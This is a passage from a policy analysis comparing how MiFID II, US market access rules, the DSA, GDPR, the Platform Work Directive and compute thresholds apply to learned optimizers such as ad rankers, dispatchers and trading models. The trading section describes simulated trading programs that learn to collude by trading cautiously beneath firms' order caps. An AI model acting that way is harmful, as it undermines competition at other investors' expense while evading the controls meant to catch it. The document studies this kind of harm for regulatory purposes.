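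- Every year, validate its algorithms and controls, and correct any deficiencies. It must also run stress tests at twice its highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

The AI Act requires nothing comparable of a price forecaster, though ESMA notes that its list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review.

### What a trading firm does not have to find out

ESMA acknowledges that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, and in its briefing it tries to apply rules written for ordinary programs to learned models. RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of the firm's algorithms, so ESMA concludes that a firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. It also expects firms to consider AI in their yearly validation and to set order limits that allow for the risks of signals from techniques such as reinforcement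 learning and deep learning, which can lead to orders without human intervention.

The main testing duties apply only to algorithms that lead to the execution of orders. A firm might therefore try to test only its hand-written trading code, not the forecaster. ESMA's broad reading makes that hard to defend, but ESMA (2026) describes the briefing as non-binding, and firms do not have to explain why they depart from it.

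A firm must test again after a material change, and ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting whenever they retrain a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a law firm's analysis of the briefing, likewise tells firms to assess the cumulative effect. A firm that updates its model's weights every night could test every night, or treat each update as minor and periodically check their combined effect. ESMA doesn't specify how far the model may drift between checks. This approach is still stricter than the AI Act's transitional rule for systems already in service.

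The controls are best at catching errors. Linklaters' *MiFID II* recounts that ESMA reviewed firms' order limits in 2024, following a 2022 flash crash in Nordic share markets. The crash began when a Citigroup trader made an input error, the sort of mistake a price or size limit should stop. ESMA found that most firms had such limits but that they were "not always robust".

A learned strategy can do harm without any such error. The limits in RTS 6 are upper bounds on how much a firm trades or how far its prices may stray. Suppose four firms each cap their orders at 10,000 shares. Competition would lead their programs to trade 5,000 at a time, but each program has learned that it earns more over time by trading 2,000. No order comes near the cap, so no control stops it. This is the kind of caution that the simulated traders in Dou and colleagues' study learned. (Market makers are a partial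 exception, because they must keep offering to buy and sell for an agreed share of the trading day.)

The test for unintended behaviour could in principle catch this, since no firm intended to stop competing. But a firm tests its program in its own environment, without its rivals' programs to trade against, so it would see a program that makes good profits.

A crash can involve many firms that each stay within their limits. Suppose several models respond to a 1% fall by selling, and each round of selling lowers the price by another 1%. After ten rounds the price is down 9.6%, though no order was more than 1% from the last price. MiFID II requires exchanges to be able to halt trading after a large price movement. A halt can stop a crash that has already begun, but a regulator can't learn from it beforehand that many firms' models would react in the same way.

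A regulator could investigate that with its existing powers. Under Article 17(2), it can require a firm to describe its strategies, limits and tests, and can request further information at any time. It could give every large firm the same hypothetical price fall and compare how their models respond. It could also ask how much compute a firm uses for training. But neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 requires regulators to run such a comparison, and unless asked, a firm only has to report that it engages in algorithmic trading.

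### US rules control the order more than the algorithm

The US market access rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), applies to brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or give others access to one. Their systems must reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The broker must generally control these checks itself. It must also review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. A hedge fund that trades through a broker's connection is subject to the broker's limits, whatever software the fund uses.

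The rule does not require anyone to test the trading program itself. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, partly makes up for this. Its *Market Access Rule* refers firms to FINRA's guidance on supervising algorithmic strategies and to a rule requiring people who design or significantly modify such strategies to register. Registration makes it easier to hold someone responsible, but it doesn't reveal what a model has learned since that person last changed it.

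In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule that came much closer to describing a learned optimizer. It would have covered any method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes", according to *SEC's New Rules on Use of Data Analytics*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Brokers and investment advisers that used such technology in dealing with investors would have had to check it for conflicts of interest and eliminate or neutralize any they found.

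Suppose a trading app learns that a customer trades more after an alert about a popular share. If the broker earns money on each trade, the app's objective conflicts with the customer's interest in trading less. The proposal would have applied even if the alert wasn't a recommendation to buy.

The SEC proposal's definition was also extremely over-inclusive. The law firm Willkie pointed out that it might cover both a hedge fund's algorithmic trading tools and a private equity fund's Excel spreadsheet. NYU's *SEC Proposes Rule to Eliminate or Neutralize Conflicts* explains that the part for brokers protected only retail investors, while the part for advisers had no such limit.

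The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, stating in *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) that it did not intend to issue a final rule and would have to publish a new proposal before acting in this area. The withdrawal makes little difference to a firm that trades only its own money, because the proposed rule concerned dealings with investors. It matters more for trading apps, whose optimizers can learn to influence customers without giving formal advice.

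### What the Digital Services Act adds

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, also defines recommender systems by function. The term covers any fully or partly automated system that a platform uses to suggest information or decide its order or prominence. This includes both a feed sorted by three fixed rules and one ranked by a deep neural network.

Online platforms, except those run by small companies, must label their ads, identify who paid for them, and tell users the main parameters that determined who sees each one (Article 26). The article also prohibits ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as ethnicity, health or political opinions. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions.

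Very large platforms, such as Facebook and Instagram, have further duties. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Under Article 34, they must assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks of their services, including risks to fundamental rights, elections, children and mental well-being. They must consider how their recommender and advertising systems contribute to those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks, and independent auditors check their compliance.

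These duties cover harms that the AI Act leaves out. Discrimination is a fundamental rights issue, so Meta must consider unequal delivery of housing ads in its DSA assessment. A very large platform must also assess foreseeable effects on elections and public debate, even if it didn't intend them, whereas the AI Act's test is intended purpose. Foreseeability is the better test for an optimizer because its side effects are unintended.

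The disclosure duties are less useful. A platform can truthfully tell users that it ranks posts by each user's past activity and likelihood of responding, without revealing that it shows lumber jobs mostly to men. The ban on using sensitive data would not stop this either, because gender is not on the list of sensitive data and a model can learn such a pattern from browsing records alone.

The risk assessment could reveal it, but the DSA leaves the method largely to the platform. Article 35 lists testing and adapting algorithms as one possible measure, but neither article specifies a test or a maximum disparity. Meta's US settlement on housing ads, by contrast, set numerical targets. A platform might conclude that it complies with the DSA without running the paired-ad tests that researchers have used.

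The European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"*, published on October 29, 2026, supports this criticism. It finds that the DSA has so far not made it clearer to outsiders whether large platforms' measures prevent their advertising systems from harming users and society. It also finds that advertisers and publishers still know too little to decide where to spend their resources, despite some piecemeal improvements under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. The study warns that growing use of AI could worsen the market's problems, and argues for filling the gaps in EU law.

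### Enforcement against the rankers themselves

The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA on December 5, 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million for the misleading blue checkmark on its accounts, a deficient public archive of ads, and obstacles to researchers who wanted data (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). Better archives and data access would help outsiders study X's ranking optimizer, but the fine did not depend on anything the optimizer had done.

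In 2026 the European Commission began to treat recommender systems as part of the problem of addictive design. It preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how features including its "highly personalised recommender system" could harm users' physical and mental well-being (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It reached a similar preliminary finding on Instagram and Facebook on July 10 (Slaughter and May, *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design*). It has also opened proceedings against the shopping platform Shein over points and other rewards for activity (DSA Observatory, *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA*, 2026).

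Preliminary findings do not establish a breach, and the companies can still contest them. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to IT-Online. The TikTok investigation also covers the "rabbit hole effect", in which a recommender leads people deeper into one kind of content. Investigating this effect could require closer study of what the recommender has learned than a complaint about autoplay does.

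These cases show an advantage of the DSA over the AI Act's ban on manipulation. The Commission can act because a platform assessed a risk badly, without having to prove impaired decisions or significant harm. But the process is slow. The Commission opened the TikTok proceedings in February 2024 and took almost two years to reach a preliminary finding, and a ranker that trains continuously could have changed a great deal in that time. The Commission's AI Office can now inspect AI systems on the same platforms, which may help it obtain evidence sooner.

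The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law expected to deal with addictive design and personalisation that exploits people's weaknesses. It could cover companies too small for the DSA's strictest duties. The Commission scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026, and the Parliament and the member states must agree on a text before it can become law.

### When is a recommendation a decision?

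The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts some of the same systems. Article 22 limits decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can generally make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or a law specifically authorizes it. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human review and contest the decision.

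A bank's automatic refusal of a loan is clearly such a decision. It is less clear whether choosing a post or an ad to show someone can be one. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, addressed recommender systems in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, whose final version it adopted on September 17, 2026. The EDPB wrote that "it cannot be excluded" that presenting particular content amounts to a decision, notably when the consequences for the person can be serious.

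That wording is cautious, and most recommendations would not qualify, because showing someone a shoe ad has no significant effect. A stronger case is a job ad that the system never shows to a woman who would have applied. But she does not know the ad existed, so she is unlikely to ask for a review. Human review is also much better suited to individual errors than to a learned tendency. Even if she asked for one, a reviewer who looked only at her case might find nothing wrong, because the skew appears only when someone compares thousands of people.

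Other parts of the guidelines may constrain an optimizer more. The EDPB says platforms should present feeds with and without profiling equally and should not nudge users towards profiling. While someone uses the version without profiling, the platform should also stop collecting and processing their data for profiling. A platform with many such users would lose some of the data it uses to train its ranker. If a platform identifies a systemic risk under the DSA, it will probably also have to do a data protection impact assessment.

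### Couriers have more protection than warehouse workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive regulates software that manages people who find work through an app. It covers automated systems that make or support decisions that significantly affect workers, including assignments, pay and account suspensions. Many of its protections also apply to self-employed couriers. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law, so its practical effect depends on what each country has done.

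A delivery platform must tell its couriers the main parameters behind these decisions and how much each one matters. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. Couriers can ask the platform to explain a decision and to review it, and the platform must answer a review request within two weeks.

Unlike the Commission's draft on high-risk AI, the directive has no general exception for neutral criteria. It covers even software that assigns orders only by distance if the assignments significantly affect couriers' work.

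At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate how the systems' decisions affect workers, including their working conditions and equal treatment, and involve workers' representatives. Suppose a dispatch model has learned to send its best-paid orders to couriers who are online every evening. If women are less often available in the evening, they will earn less per hour on average, even though the model has no variable for sex. An evaluation that compares earnings could reveal this without anyone inspecting the model. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take steps that can include changing the system or stopping its use.

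Of all the provisions in these laws, this one comes closest to requiring a test of what an optimizer has learned. Its weakness is that a model that retrains daily can change a lot in the two years between evaluations. Each platform's evaluation also covers only its own workers, so nobody has to examine how pay changes when several platforms' pricing models respond to one another.

An ordinary employer that uses similar software in its own warehouse falls outside the directive, but general laws still apply and can set firm limits. EU employers must assess risks to their workers' health and safety, whatever the source. EU rules on driving time require most drivers of lorries above 3.5 tonnes to take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours at the wheel, and companies must plan work so that drivers can take it. A route that leaves no time for the break is unlawful whether a person or software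 planned it. However, vans that deliver parcels within one country are usually too light for these rules to apply.

California regulates warehouse quotas in much the same way. Since 2022, large warehouse employers there have had to tell workers their quotas, and they may not impose a quota that prevents meal breaks, rest breaks or use of the bathroom. Both rules apply whether a manager or a model sets the quota.

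All these protections concern the individual worker, but much of Amazon's planning software allocates goods, trucks and robots. Outside machinery safety, hardly any sector law requires a company to disclose or test how it makes such choices. No study described so far has found harm in this area, however, so it is not yet clear that this is a gap the law should fill.

### Which omissions matter most?

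The laws differ in what they leave out:

| Law | Must someone test what the system has learned? | Must the company report its scale? | Must anyone assess effects across firms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiFID II and RTS 6 | Partly, but each firm tests alone | Only if the regulator asks | No, though exchanges can halt trading |
| US market access rule | No | No | No |
| DSA, very large platforms | Only if the platform chooses that method | Only if the Commission asks | No |
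| GDPR, Article 22 | No | No | No |
| Platform Work Directive | Partly, through effects on workers | No | No |

The evidence makes the lack of a required test most serious for job and housing ads. After Meta's housing settlement and the audits of Facebook, a regulator could demand a specific test without waiting for better research. The experiments on X justify testing feeds for effects on political opinion, but they don't yet provide an agreed measure or an acceptable limit, so the DSA's open-ended assessment is easier to defend for feeds.

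Effects across firms are the more serious omission in pricing. In the German petrol study, margins in two-station markets rose only when both stations adopted pricing software, so assessing either station's program alone could easily have missed the effect. Competition law may not help, because it generally requires agreement or coordination between the companies. For trading, the direct evidence is still a simulation, which is too little to justify new limits on trading firms but enough for regulators to use their existing powers to test several firms' models together.

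The documented harms give much less reason to worry that companies don't report the size of their models. Researchers found skewed job ads on Facebook years before Meta announced GEM, and petrol pricing software may not even learn. A different reporting duty made the petrol study possible. German stations must report every price change to the competition authority, so researchers could compare margins across competing stations without seeing any company's software.

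## How well does training compute pick out the systems that matter?

The training compute thresholds in the EU, California and New York apply only to general-purpose models. Legislators could leave out that condition, as New York's did at first. Whether this would help depends on how closely training compute tracks the harm an ad ranker or a price forecaster can do, and on whether anyone can work out how much compute was used to train such a model.

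### The case for a threshold

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is currently the best way to choose which general-purpose models regulators should examine. It is a single number that is easy to calculate. A developer can estimate it before training starts, so a regulator can ask for precautions, such as protection against theft, while the model is still being built. Cloud companies can check it from their records of chip use without seeing the model. A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods usually gets a weaker model.

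Large training runs are expensive, so a high compute threshold spares small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips costs about $70 million for a run of 10²⁶ operations and about $7 million for one of 10²⁵.

More training compute lowers a model's prediction error, a lower error usually makes the model more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage if people misuse it or rely on it when it fails. Each of these links is loose, so Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and would use it only as an initial filter. A company whose model crossed the compute threshold would have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needs.

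*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) also treats the threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that compute should not determine whether a company may go ahead with something risky.

When a threshold is used this way, covering a harmless model does little damage, because the developer only has to file a notice and run some tests. Missing a harmful model is worse, because the regulator may never look at it.

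### Hooker's criticism, and what has changed since

Hooker (2024) thinks, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, that thresholds will miss many small but capable models. On a public leaderboard of open language models, the best scores of models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Better data and training methods can therefore replace a lot of compute. Hooker also points out that thresholds treat two models with the same training compute alike, even if only one has had safety training. She adds that no government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations.

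Heim and Koessler reply that this criticism overlooks the limited role they give thresholds. Hooker would accept compute as one measure among several, so the two positions are closer than they seem. They differ mainly on how much it matters that thresholds miss some models. Heim and Koessler worry most about new and unpredictable abilities, which they expect in the largest models, while Hooker gives more weight to harm from models already in use.

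Later work has mostly strengthened Hooker's case. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that a developer who uses 100 to 1,000 times more compute on each answer can cut training compute about a hundredfold without losing performance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this, distillation and low-compute fine-tuning among the ways to gain capability without reaching a threshold. Kuaishou's ad system already benefits from a similar trade. Searching more thoroughly while serving ads raised revenue almost as much as using a model ten times larger.

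A fixed threshold also becomes less meaningful as algorithms improve. According to research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months. At that rate, after three years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP using a sixteenth of the compute, or about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

More and more models cross the thresholds. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and knew of none above 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 there will be 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶. That many models could overwhelm regulators.

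*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends that an expert panel regularly revise the compute limits. Hooker would instead cover the top 5 to 10% of models each year, ranked on an index of several measures, and might compare specialised models only with one another. In that case, if companies reported 200 advertising models, the regulator would examine 10 to 20. But the regulator can't rank models it doesn't know about, and advertising and trading companies publish little about theirs, so every company would have to report its models before the regulator could decide which to examine.

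### Size is a poor guide to harm from narrow models

In advertising, the early steps of Heim and Koessler's argument are well supported. Hou and colleagues found that prediction error falls steadily with compute, and Meta's ad models with lower error raised conversions. But no study described so far supports the step from capability to harm by showing that a more accurate ranker delivers job ads less equally or puts more angry posts in feeds.

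Some evidence suggests that training compute matters little. Meta's correction for housing ads reduced the skew by adjusting bids, without changing the ranker's training compute. The pricing software at German petrol stations may not have been trained at all. Heim and Koessler do not claim that compute tracks such harms, and they would address bias and discrimination mainly through rules on how companies use AI, whatever the model's size.

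A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP with no generality condition might cover GEM, Meta's largest advertising model. It would miss LinkedIn's feed ranker and Kuaishou's ad model, although both have measurable effects on very large businesses. A threshold of 10²³ FLOP would probably still miss both. Kuaishou's model has 160 million parameters, so by the standard formula it would have to train on about 100 trillion tokens to reach that amount. The lower threshold would also cover large weather models, which it isn't meant to cover.

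Parameter counts are even worse, because a recommender's lookup tables inflate them. For a ranker with a trillion parameters in its tables and a billion elsewhere, trained on a trillion examples, the standard formula gives about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the tables and 6 × 10²¹ without them. Whether the ranker crosses a threshold of 10²³ therefore depends on whether the tables are counted.

The lower figure is the better measure of compute, but it leaves out part of what makes the ranker effective. Larger tables let the model store more about each person, and looking up a row takes almost no arithmetic. A company could therefore improve its ranker by enlarging the tables while barely changing its compute total.

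### When does a model stop training?

Heim and Koessler assume that a model has one large training run and much smaller adjustments afterwards. Rankers that learn from each day's clicks do not fit this pattern. Suppose a platform spends 2 × 10²² FLOP a day on a ranker, first for an initial run of 30 days and then on daily updates. After two years, its total depends on the counting rule:

| What counts | Total after two years | Above 10²⁵? |
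|---|---|---|
| Initial run only | 6 × 10²³ | No |
| All training since the start | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes, from day 500 |
| The last twelve months | 7.3 × 10²⁴ | No |

Heim and Koessler would count only the initial training run, partly because fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute. They found one case where it took 14% and, as an exception, a small robotics model where it took 200%. In the example, the updates have used more compute than the initial run after a month, so leaving them out would ignore most of the training.

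Pistillo and Villalobos would count later training once it adds up to more than 15% of the original compute. The platform would reach that point after four and a half days of updates. They derive the figure from a scaling law for language models, in which error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.15. They treat a 2% fall in error as the smallest reliable improvement, and achieving it takes

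(1 / 0.98)^(1 / 0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute, or 14.4% more. In advertising, much smaller improvements matter. Xiong and colleagues consider a 0.02% reduction in normalized entropy commercially significant, so there is no particular reason to use 15% for an ad ranker.

If all training since the start counts, the total can only rise. A ranker may then cross the threshold simply because it has been in service for years, even if its oldest updates no longer affect its predictions much. The total is also hard to predict. The European Commission expects providers of general-purpose models to estimate their compute before the main training run begins, and accepts an error of up to 30%. For a ranker that never stops training, such an estimate would depend mostly on guessing when the company will replace it.

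A twelve-month window suits annual reporting and better reflects the model now in use. But a model with an enormous initial run would drop below the threshold a year later, while keeping much of what it had learned. A legislator could avoid this by counting the compute from either the initial run or the last twelve months, whichever is larger.

### One teacher and 300 students

Distillation makes it unclear which model's training compute a law should count. Suppose a law sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for any kind of model. A platform trains a teacher model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and distils it into 300 students, each trained with 10²¹ FLOP. The teacher is too slow to serve ads, so only the students choose them. The teacher exceeds the threshold, but each student falls far below it unless the teacher's compute is also counted.

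| Counting rule | Compute counted | What the law covers |
|---|---|---|
| Each model alone | Teacher 3 × 10²⁵, each student 10²¹ | The teacher only |
| Students inherit the teacher's compute | Teacher 3 × 10²⁵, each student 3.0001 × 10²⁵ | All 301 models |
| The whole family together | 3.03 × 10²⁵ | One family |

If each model's training compute is counted separately, every student is at a ten-thousandth of the threshold, and the law covers only the teacher, which never chooses an ad. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a similar arrangement as a loophole, in which a developer keeps a large teacher off the market and releases only its students. In advertising, companies have an ordinary engineering reason to do this.

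The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also leave the teacher model's training compute out of a student model's total. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, counts the original model's compute towards its smaller variants. This appears to conflict with the guidelines, which expressly exclude "parent model(s) used in distillation".

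But some of the teacher's compute may still count toward the student's total. The Commission counts compute used to generate non-public synthetic training data toward the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Prediction accounts for about a third of training compute, so running the teacher once over all its own training data would take about 10²⁵ FLOP. If the teacher's predictions are synthetic data, a student that learned from predictions on 1% of that data would add 10²³ FLOP to its total, a hundred times the compute used in its own training. The Commission does not say whether such predictions count, or how to divide the compute among 300 students that use the same predictions.

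Pistillo and Villalobos suggest lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models, because distillation can produce a comparable language model with up to about a tenth of the compute. The lower threshold still would not cover the students in the example, each of which used only a thousandth of that amount of compute. Their teacher used 30,000 times as much compute as each student.

Their other proposal is to cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold. This would cover the models that choose the ads, but could require 301 separate assessments of what is largely one product. The rule would also need to limit how far compute is inherited. Meta passes what GEM has learned through intermediate models to others, and if every model inherited its teacher's total, the original compute would count toward every later generation.

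Adding up the whole family's compute gives nearly the same total as the teacher alone, because the students contribute only 1%. The sum matters more when there is no large teacher. A trading firm with a thousand forecasting models of 2 × 10²² FLOP each has used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, though each model is far below the threshold. But some of the models may be unrelated experiments, so the law would have to define a family, perhaps as models that share a teacher or contribute to the same decisions. Hooker raises this problem for systems in which several models process an input in sequence, as in an ad auction.

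For an advertising platform, the family total is the most sensible of these rules. The company would file one notice, and the regulator could then ask for tests of the student models that deliver job and housing ads. Testing only the teacher model could miss a skew that a student model had learned from its own data.

### A separate threshold for advertising or trading?

A legislator could also set a lower threshold for one field, as President Biden's revoked order did for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler would first ask whether risk in that field rises with compute and whether the threshold would cover a manageable number of developers. They were unsure whether biology met either condition. Specialised biological tools typically need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so many developers could reach a low threshold.

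The biological threshold also shows how such a rule can go wrong. Hooker notes that one protein model exceeded it sixfold without clearly being more dangerous than earlier models, and that a developer could avoid it by keeping biological data under half of the training data. A rule for models trained "primarily" on advertising data might likewise not apply to GEM, which trains on ordinary posts as well as ads. Defining the field by the model's purpose would be safer.

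Low training costs are another obstacle, because a threshold low enough to catch small rankers would clearly also cover small businesses. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a run of 10²³ FLOP would cost about $70,000, and training one of the student models in the example would cost about $700. The true figures would be higher because recommenders use chips less efficiently. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with the number of users to find the most widely used models. This would suit advertising better, since Kuaishou's small model serves more than 400 million people.

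To justify a compute threshold for advertising systems, researchers would need to show that harm rises with training compute. A platform could train the same ranker with 10¹⁹, 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, keep the data and objective fixed, and run the same paired job ads through each version. If the gap between men's and women's shares of the audience stayed at about 10 percentage points, there would be no reason to set a threshold in that range. If the gap jumped to 25 points between 10²¹ and 10²², a regulator could defend requiring tests of job ads above a threshold near 10²¹. The regulator would also need to know how many companies train models with that much compute.

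There is even less evidence for a compute threshold in trading, where firms don't publish scaling results or the compute used for individual models. In Dou and colleagues' simulation, very simple programs learned to collude, and in noisy markets their profits depended on their forgetting rate, which a firm can change without using more compute.

A regulator could test this by having several firms' models trade against one another in a simulated market, then repeating the simulation with versions trained on a tenth and a hundredth of the compute. If the versions trained on more compute earned more at other investors' expense or made a simulated crash worse, the regulator would know roughly where to set a threshold. Until then, the evidence supports at most requiring the largest trading firms to report their compute, so that the regulator knows whose models to test.

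## Can a law be scoped by what a system is able to do?

Capability-based scoping applies a law to a system because of what the system can do, regardless of how much compute went into it. US law similarly limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, however they are made, and laboratories test the products for it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert working group, gives this example and recommends choosing thresholds that match a law's purpose. A law meant to stop people from misusing an ability should therefore measure that ability.

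A capability threshold doesn't go out of date when training takes less compute, because the law still applies if a developer achieves the same test score with a sixteenth as much. Distillation is also easier to handle, because a regulator can test the small student model that chooses the ads without deciding how much of its teacher's compute to count. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already define capability levels that trigger stronger security and deployment controls.

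"Capability" can mean general ability across many tasks, a specific dangerous ability such as hacking, or the power to change outcomes in the world. Existing benchmarks measure the first two, so an ad ranker scores zero on most of them even if it has much power over what people buy.

### Most benchmarks need a system that can answer questions

While the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, compared four ways to decide whether a system is general:

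- quantity, or how many distinct tasks on an agreed list it can do
- performance, or how well it does them
- adaptability, or how easily it takes on a new task, ideally with few or no examples
- emergence, or whether larger versions gain abilities that smaller ones lack.

They would treat a system as general if it passed an agreed threshold on any of these, though they think the four work best together.

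GEM, Meta's large advertising model, would score low on quantity, the number of tasks it can do. One possible list of tasks, BIG-bench, has 213 for language models, such as identifying legal chess moves. GEM can't take a written question, so it would score zero on all of them. Another list, O*NET, has 19,500 tasks from human occupations, and an ad ranker might match a few. But the count depends on how finely the list divides the work. O*NET treats "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as separate tasks. By that standard, a ranker with 20 advertising objectives might be doing 20 tasks instead of one.

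Adaptability is the test GEM is most likely to pass, because Meta transfers what GEM learns to other models, but those models all make the same sort of prediction. Uuk and colleagues were looking for systems that can take on a different kind of task, which a facial recognition system cannot. GEM would probably fail the emergence test too, because the published results for Meta's ad models show prediction error falling smoothly with compute, not new abilities appearing. Uuk and colleagues intended the four tests to exclude narrow systems, so that the rules for general ones could be strict without burdening developers of simpler software.

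Tests for dangerous abilities have the same limitation. The classified cyber benchmarks under the June 2026 order presumably test whether a model can find or exploit software flaws, and nobody can give an ad ranker that task. A score of zero would correctly indicate that the ranker can't hack, but it wouldn't be evidence that its ads are harmless.

Benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, are not much better suited to these systems. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that agents have no standard definition and that methods for evaluating them remain limited or inconsistent in places. One index the paper describes gives an agent +1 for using the best tool, −1 for misusing one and −0.5 for ignoring a better one, which doesn't suit an ad ranker because it has no tools to choose between.

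A measure used for navigation also works for delivery routes. It divides the shortest possible distance by the distance travelled, and gives zero if the agent never arrives. A planner that chooses a 50 km route when the shortest is 40 km scores 0.8. But this measures only the quality of the route, so a planner could score 1 while leaving the driver no time for a break.

### Four features of agency

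Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, offer a description that fits learned optimizers better. They treat agency as a matter of degree and identify four features that increase it, especially in combination:

- underspecification: the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so
- directness of impact: its actions affect the world without a person stepping in
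- goal-directedness: it acts as if its designers built it to achieve a measurable objective
- long-term planning: its decisions depend on one another over time, or it predicts far ahead.

They give no numerical scale, so the ratings here are rough judgements based on how companies and regulators describe these systems.

| Feature | Product-ad ranker | Delivery dispatch | Price forecaster with hand-written trading code | Fixed price-matching rule |
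|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Directness of impact | High | High | High | High |
| Goal-directedness | High | High | High | Low |
| Long-term planning | Usually low | Low to medium | Low | Low |

Engineers tell an ad ranker to raise conversions without specifying which ads to show, and nobody approves each choice. Dispatch software plans ahead a little when it holds back an order for a courier who will soon be free. The price-matching rule rates high only on directness, yet it could raise petrol margins as much as a learned program would. A law that required all four features would therefore miss some software that matters.

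A law scoped by directness alone would cover far too much. Chan and colleagues point out that many factory robots work without an operator but affect only the product they are making, so they have autonomy but little agency.

Of the four features, long-term planning probably varies most between companies. Chan and colleagues report that Meta, YouTube and Spotify had already deployed recommenders that use reinforcement learning, and that Amazon had applied it to its supply chain. A recommender trained to maximize engagement over months would rate high on all four. Chan and colleagues are particularly concerned about harms that build up slowly from many small decisions, and they mention evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the US.

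*The AI Agent Index* (2025) later used the same four features to explain the risks of agents built on foundation models, such as an agent that hacks websites by itself. Chan and colleagues had a broader group in mind, so a legislator who borrowed the features from the later work could easily leave out recommenders again.

### Approval, time and reach

A regulator could ask what a system may do without approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from operator at the lowest level to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer at the highest. It treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability, and suggests certificates stating how much autonomy an agent has. People can only observe an ad auction, because nobody could approve its choices within milliseconds. The same is true of most high-frequency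 trading and of an automatic traffic light, so the highest level would include both powerful and trivial systems.

Whether anyone can undo the action also matters. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who approves it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) contrasts an agent that saves reversible changes to a code repository with one that sends commands to an industrial chemical process. Amazon's software can revise a delivery plan until someone acts on it. A social media company can restore last month's ranker, but people on X kept following the accounts that the ranked feed had led them to.

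Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate agents from 0 to 5 by how much they can change and where they act. The environment can be simulated, physical, or "mediated", meaning that the agent affects the outside world only through people. An agent with a small effect on a physical environment gets a 3, as does one with an intermediate effect on a mediated environment. A warehouse robot planner and a persuasive ad ranker could therefore get the same score.

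Trading is harder to place. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that recommends trades with one that executes them. But an order on an electronic exchange fits none of their three environments well, because it needs no human intermediary and moves no physical object. Their rating scale also doesn't measure how many people are affected, though they suggest that later versions could include scale, speed and reversibility.

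The settings of a system trained by reinforcement learning partly show how far ahead it optimizes. These systems commonly multiply each future reward by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. The resulting weights add up to 1 / (1 − γ), which is a rough measure of how many steps ahead the system optimizes. With one step a day, a γ of 0.9 gives about 10 days and a γ of 0.99 gives about 100. A regulator could ask for this number, but would also need to ask how the company chooses between versions of the system, because a company that picks between them in a two-month test is also optimizing over two months, whatever γ is.

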